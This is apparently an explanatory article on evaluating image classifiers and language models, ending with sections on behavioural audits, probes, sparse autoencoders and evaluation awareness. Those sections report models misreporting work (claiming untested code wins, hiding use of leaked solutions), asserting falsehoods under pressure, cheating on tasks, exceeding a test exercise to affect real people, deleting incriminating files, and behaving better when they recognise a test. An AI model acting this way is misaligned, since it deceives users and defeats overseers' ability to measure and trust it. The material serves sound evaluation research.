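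### The worst axis and pass marks

An average is a poor rule when one serious weakness makes a network unusable. A tester can instead rank networks by how each one does on its worst axis. The table compares this rule with QUBA and mean rank for the five networks with the highest QUBA scores. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded published scores, and the mean ranks use QUBA's weights.

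| Network | QUBA score | Mean rank among the five | Worst axis, in standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 2.5 | −0.7 (size) |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 3.2 | −3.1 (calibration) |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 2.8 | −0.8 (size) |
| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 3.6 | −3.1 (calibration) |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 2.8 | −0.1 (calibration) |

Ranking each network by its worst axis moves EfficientNet-B6 from fifth place to first, because it has no serious weakness, and drops Hiera-B-Plus from second to joint last. This rule treats one standard deviation as equally serious on every axis, though few users would care as much about size as about calibration. It also ignores improvements on any axis but the worst. A developer can raise a network's place by persuading the tester to leave out its weakest axis.

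Corso and colleagues considered using each model's worst result across the three kinds of changed data as its combined score. They chose the average instead because they wanted the top models to do well on all three. An average doesn't ensure this, since a model that scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 has the same average as one that scores 0.8 on all three.

A tester can set a pass mark for each axis and reject any network that misses one. The axes don't need a common scale, but someone has to justify each pass mark. If the pass mark on every axis were the average of the 326 networks, none of the five in the table would pass. EfficientNet-B6 would fail only because its calibration error is 0.0048, above the average of 0.0045.

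Corso and colleagues set no pass marks because the acceptable failure rate depends on the use. Aviation rules can require fewer than one failure in a billion hours, while doctors may accept a much higher rate if the alternative is also risky. Pass marks are easy to manipulate if the tester sets them after seeing the results. Passing every test also gets harder as a suite grows. A sound network with a 5% chance of failing each of nine independent tests by bad luck has a 37% chance of failing at least one.

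### One measure for every kind of input

Much of the difficulty in combining scores comes from their different units. *A comprehensive assessment benchmark for rigorously evaluating deep learning image classifiers* (Spratling, 2025) avoids this by using one measure for five kinds of input: clean images, corrupted images, attacked images, images of unknown classes and unrecognisable images such as random noise.

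The network may refuse to answer. It rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold, which the tester sets so that the network accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly. The measure, called the detection accuracy rate, is the share of images that the network handles correctly:

| Image | Network accepts it | Network rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, label would be right | Correct | Error |
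| Known class, label would be wrong | Error | Correct |
| Unknown class or unrecognisable | Error | Correct |

The same threshold applies to all five kinds of input. Earlier tests of unknown classes often used a different threshold for each data set, which a deployed network could not do. Spratling calculates the rate for each kind of input and averages the five. Otherwise, adding data sets of unknown classes would favour networks that are good at rejecting them.

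He first tested the benchmark on ResNet-18 networks he had trained in different ways. PixMix and RegMixup are training methods that blend each image with other pictures. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown class | Unrecognisable | Mean | Mean with 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 48.1 |
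| Noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 50.9 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 | 48.1 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 | 56.3 |

PixMix has the best mean score but handles only 5.6% of attacked images correctly. Adversarial training does best on attacked images, but its network accepts most of the unrecognisable images as real objects, which a test of robustness alone would not have shown. Ranking the networks by their worst result instead of their mean would put the one trained with noise first.

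The ranking also depends on the threshold. When the network has to accept 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly, ordinary training falls from third place to last, just behind adversarial training. PixMix came first on CIFAR-100 as well, but RegMixup fell from second to fourth.

When the scores share a unit, their mean is the share of inputs a network would handle correctly if all five kinds of input were equally common. Few products receive such an even mix. If 90% of inputs were clean, 9% corrupted and 1% from unknown classes, a network trained with PixMix would handle 92.2% correctly and one with ordinary training 91.9%, so PixMix's lead would shrink from 11 points to 0.3.

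The results for attacked images may be too favourable. AutoAttack tries to change the label, but an attacker who knows about the threshold would also try to make the network confident in the wrong label. Developers could train a network to reject the four published types of unrecognisable image without making it better at rejecting others. Even so, Spratling found that networks almost always did worst on attacked or unrecognisable images. An earlier version of the measure, by Zhu and colleagues (2024), had left out both kinds of image.

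### The suites side by side

| Suite | Axes | Access needed | Networks tested | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23-metric framework | Accuracy, robustness, neuron behaviour, coverage | Weights | Defended and undefended networks on three image collections | Separate scores |
| AI-Compass (Zhu and colleagues) | Accuracy, altered data, robustness, interpretability, pruning | Weights, training data and test data | Six networks for images and text | Points out of five on a radar chart |
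| *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse and colleagues) | Nine, including three kinds of robustness, calibration and size | Weights | 326 image classifiers | QUBA score |
| Holistic reliability (Corso and colleagues) | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness, calibration, detection | Weights | 521 image classifiers | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Detection accuracy rate (Spratling) | Five kinds of input | Weights for the attacks, confidence for the rest | ResNet-18 with five kinds of training, and leading networks from RobustBench | Share of inputs handled correctly |

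The three suites with a calculated overall score include no neuron-level tests and don't score explanations.

### Evidence that a suite predicts failures

None of these studies compares its scores with records of failures in use, so there is no direct evidence that one suite predicts failures better than another. That comparison requires predictions that could turn out to be wrong, such as how often a network will fail, rather than only a score such as 4.2 points for ResNet-50.

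Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, describe a method that does produce such a prediction. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how robust the network is in each, and weight the cells by how often they will occur in use. This gives an estimated probability of error per input. Suppose a ship-recognition network fails on 1% of images in clear weather and 20% in fog, while a rival fails on 2% and 5%. In a port with fog 5% of the time, the first network should fail on 1.95% of images and the rival on 2.15%. With fog half the time, the figures are 10.5% and 3.5%, which reverses the ranking. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) develops the method further for autonomous vehicles.

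A fair comparison of suites would need many networks trained for the same task. Researchers would publish each suite's predictions before deployment, then have people label a random sample of the inputs received in deployment and count the errors. They should include networks that failed the tests, perhaps by running them in the background without acting on their answers, because otherwise they would have results only for networks that the suites had approved. A useful suite would have to predict the errors better than clean accuracy does, since clean accuracy takes almost no effort to measure.

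Checking whether a suite's scores predict error rates would take a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 1.2%, researchers would need about 43,000 labelled inputs for each network. They would also need many networks, because if the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with error rates across 20 networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77.

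Researchers could run an easier first test with the data that Corso and colleagues used. The cancer images include some from hospitals that contributed no training data, and the wildlife photographs include some from new cameras. Researchers could calculate each suite's score without these images and check how well it predicts accuracy on them. Corso and colleagues instead included accuracy on these images in their score. They did compare the different kinds of changed data, and found that a model's accuracy on one kind was more closely related to its ordinary accuracy than to its accuracy on another kind. On the cancer images, however, ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor.

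## Joint testing of large language models

Most of the suites described so far test networks that choose one label from a fixed list. A large language model writes text, and as an agent it can also run programs, edit files or send emails, so testers often have no single correct answer to compare its output with. They still use all three families of test, but in a different form.

| Family | Image classifiers | Language models |
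|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Noise, blur and tiny pixel changes | Reworded, misleading or hostile text |
| Interpretability | Maps of the input pixels | Concepts read from activations inside the model |
| Neuron-level | Coverage, sensitivity and ablation of neurons | Suppression of learned features and directions |

Engineers can still measure neuron coverage in a language model, as Ren and colleagues did, but most internal tests now examine combinations of neurons.

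### Reworded, misleading and hostile prompts

Text has no measure of distance as useful as the limit *ε* on changes to an image. Adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while a paraphrase can change every word without affecting it. A person or another model therefore has to judge whether an altered prompt should still get the same response.

Stanford researchers released HELM in 2022 and scored 30 models on seven measures, including accuracy, calibration, robustness and toxicity. To measure robustness, they made small changes to the questions, such as typing errors, and counted each model's worst result on each question. Testers should do the same with attacks on images. DecodingTrust (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight areas. GPT-4 did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with hostile instructions, possibly because it followed instructions more closely.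 Both suites are now mainly of historical interest, since they tested models much weaker than today's and mostly short answers.

MASK, a newer test, records a model's answer to a plain question, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of the new model, includes MASK. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert something false, such as that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but harmless. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this because the model answers correctly without pressure.

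Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because an attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

A model that refused every request would resist every attack, so developers also count refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often.

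### Behavioural suites in 2026

Anthropic's main behavioural suite is an automated audit. An investigator model receives a short instruction describing a situation to explore, then plays the user and often simulates the agent's tools. A model scores the conversations on dozens of traits, such as deceiving the user, claiming to have finished an unfinished task, or acting without a required approval. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations from about 2,100 instructions.

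The honesty results show that one axis can still combine several properties. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models, but on MASK it was less honest than recent ones. In a third test, Anthropic gave it coding tasks whose solutions had accidentally been left in the files. It used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A single honesty score would depend heavily on which of these tests it included.

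The model that does the scoring needs testing too. Mythos 5.1 rated bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that another copy of Claude was responsible.

Outside institutes run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 includes new scenarios that measure attempts to leave the test environment and harmful actions taken after a model concludes that its surroundings are simulated.

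With all of these suites, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a weakness with no close equivalent in image testing. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model sometimes mentions it in its reasoning or answer, but if it doesn't, the tester has to examine the model's internals to detect it.

### Linear probes

As a language model processes a token, each block adds its output to a list of running totals called the residual stream. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular weighted sum of these totals. For example, adding the outputs of the cat-and-car and cat-and-boat neurons described earlier gives a direction for cats, because the sum is 2 for a cat and 1 for a car or a boat.

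A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. To build one, a tester

1. collects texts that contain the concept and similar texts that don't;
2. runs the model on them and records the activations *a* at one layer;
3. finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that best separate the two groups;
4. measures how well the probe classifies new texts.

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

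A quicker method uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the direction:

*d* = average *a* with the concept − average *a* without it

Suppose the average activations are (3, 1) for texts with the concept and (1, 2) for texts without it. The direction is the difference between them, (2, −1). The first average scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and the second scores 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 2.5. A new text with activations (2.5, 1.2) scores 3.8, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as containing the concept.

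A probe can be highly accurate on new texts without having found the intended concept. If all the test-like examples were formal and all the others friendly, the probe might detect tone instead. The tester can check this by running the probe on friendly tests and formal conversations. A large, complicated probe may also compute the concept from other information, which is one reason to keep the probe simple.

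Even a correct probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test this, a tester subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activations while the model is running and watches whether its behaviour changes:

*a*′ = *a* − *c* × *d*

Researchers call this steering. It resembles ablation, but it acts on a combination of neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that looks for concepts without being told what they are. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list, then tries to rebuild the original:

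*f* = ReLU(*Ea* + *e*)

*â* = *Df* + *c*

The numbers in *f* show how strongly each feature is active, and each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Engineers record activations from a large amount of text and adjust *E*, *e*, *D* and *c* to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ *f*ⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features. In the cat example, the activation (1, 1) can be rebuilt from one unit each of a car feature and a boat feature, a total of 2, or from 1.41 units of a single cat feature with direction (0.71, 0.71). The second option has the smaller penalty, so training favours it. If a text about a car and a boat also produced (1, 1), the SAE would wrongly activate the cat feature.

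People or language models label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which words it makes the model more likely to write. The labels can therefore be wrong in the same way as descriptions of single neurons.

### Testing the tools

An SAE can rebuild activations accurately and still be of little use. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore scores SAEs in eight ways.

| Measure | What the tester checks |
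|---|---|
| Core metrics | How many features are active, and how well the model works with the rebuilt activations |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a description of a feature predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to classify a concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature goes silent when a more specific one takes over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one fact, such as a city's country, leaves other facts alone |
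| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's features harms only the probe for that concept |
| Unlearning | Whether switching features off removes one body of knowledge and spares the rest |

Better scores on the usual measures, accurate rebuilding with few features, did not reliably bring better scores on the more practical ones.

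*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares a wider range of methods on four tasks and five language models. One track looks for circuits, the parts of a model and the connections between them that matter most for a task. The tester keeps only the parts that a method ranks highest and measures how faithfully they reproduce the full model's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, much like an insertion score.

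The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 27 and 35, which requires carrying a 1, and then adds 21 and 35, which doesn't. If the method has correctly located the carry, copying that part of the activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 62 to 52.

Distributed alignment search did best on this track. It learns which directions to swap by training on examples of the expected change. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, which counts against using SAEs to locate a known variable. However, the comparison favours a method that learns from labelled examples, and an SAE may still be useful for finding something the tester didn't think to look for.

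Teams that later competed on the same benchmark substantially improved results on the second track by using nonlinear methods. These improvements need careful interpretation, because a more flexible method can fit a variable that the model doesn't store in any simple form.

Researchers still disagree about SAEs. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that evaluates SAEs with contrasting texts, cites one study in which simple baselines outperformed them. It also cites a study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found SAEs good for steering if the tester selects the right features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the benchmarks and cites earlier work showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so a feature's absence from one SAE is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

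### What suppression showed in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, combines behavioural and internal tests. Anthropic believed this was the first white-box audit of a leading language model before release.

One behavioural test gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never did, but in more than 80% of the scenarios its text mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Discarding those scenarios would have left fewer than 20, and the model might have recognised the test in some of these without mentioning it.

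Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with a version from early in the later stages of training. Features labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content" and "machine-generated text" were among those whose activations grew most on tests of misbehaviour. For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing could not have caused the increase.

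They then suppressed 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one about an AI being tested and another about an AI having a conversation.

| Test | Responses that mentioned testing | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
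| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0 | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

In the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention testing less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features, which reduced mentions of testing by less and never led to a harmful action, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to produce the effect.

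The control is incomplete, however, because the random features had the same strength as the ten chosen SAE features, but the four directions from contrasting prompts had different strengths. Anthropic also adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without garbled text. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning about whether to do so. Anthropic accepts that steering may simply have made it reason less well.

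Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions in 100 scenarios, but the internal test suggests that this result depended partly on the model treating the scenarios as tests, which the behavioural score alone could not show. Evaluation awareness does not appear to explain the whole improvement over Claude Sonnet 4, because Sonnet 4.5 took fewer harmful actions than the older model even under the most effective suppression of that awareness. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression and in some cases exceeded Sonnet 4's rate of harmful actions, which suggests that later training also brought real improvement.

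To check whether the same features mattered without steering, Anthropic ran the earlier version ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted which would be harmful better than chance, but only weakly, so they account for at most a small part of the variation.

### Newer models and conflicting measurements

By June 2026, Anthropic was running probes on every transcript from most of Claude Mythos 5's later training. It also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short written description. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features but can contain made-up details, so Anthropic doesn't treat them as a reliable record of the model's reasoning.

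Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 using probes, the written descriptions, and a follow-up question to the model about how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three measures distinguished audits from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with each other across audit transcripts. For scenarios based on real coding sessions, the probe scores were close to those for actual use, while the other two measures were clearly higher. A developer who used only the probes might have concluded that these scenarios were realistic enough.

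The suppression test also gave less clear results than the one on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tried three directions on 200 scenarios, along with five control directions built from unrelated sentences, such as ones about a train arriving and leaving. Only one of the three both reduced mentions of testing and clearly increased misbehaviour. Anthropic built it from prompts about agents that behave differently when watched, so it may represent deception as well as awareness of a test. Some control directions changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to evaluation awareness.

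For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied the written descriptions to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In one, the model rewrote part of a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run the code. The description of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone proves that the claim was false, but the description suggests that the model also represented it as false, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

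Most of these transcripts came from flagged conversations with an early version of the model, so they can't show how common such behaviour is in the released version. They also can't reveal a fault that never triggered the behavioural monitoring.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the behavioural scores.

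### Who can run these tests

Anyone can probe a model whose weights are public. Google has released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its open Gemma models under the name Gemma Scope, so researchers don't have to train their own. Outsiders studying the leading closed models usually depend on what the developer gives them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 through an online interface that showed the model's written reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic provided ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked from online access and some information from Anthropic. This access does not allow probes or suppression, which need the model's activations. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both sets of tests, although METR approved the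 final wording.

Outsiders can check a system card's findings about a model's behaviour much more easily than its findings about the model's internals. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the outside testers AISI and Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 was better than earlier models at recognising tests.

A tester without access to activations can change what the prompt says about testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

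peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task. The line may also have worked as a reminder to behave well, whether or not the model had already recognised the test. But the experiment needs no weights, and it measures the size and direction of the effect on behaviour, which cheema found missing from Anthropic's account.
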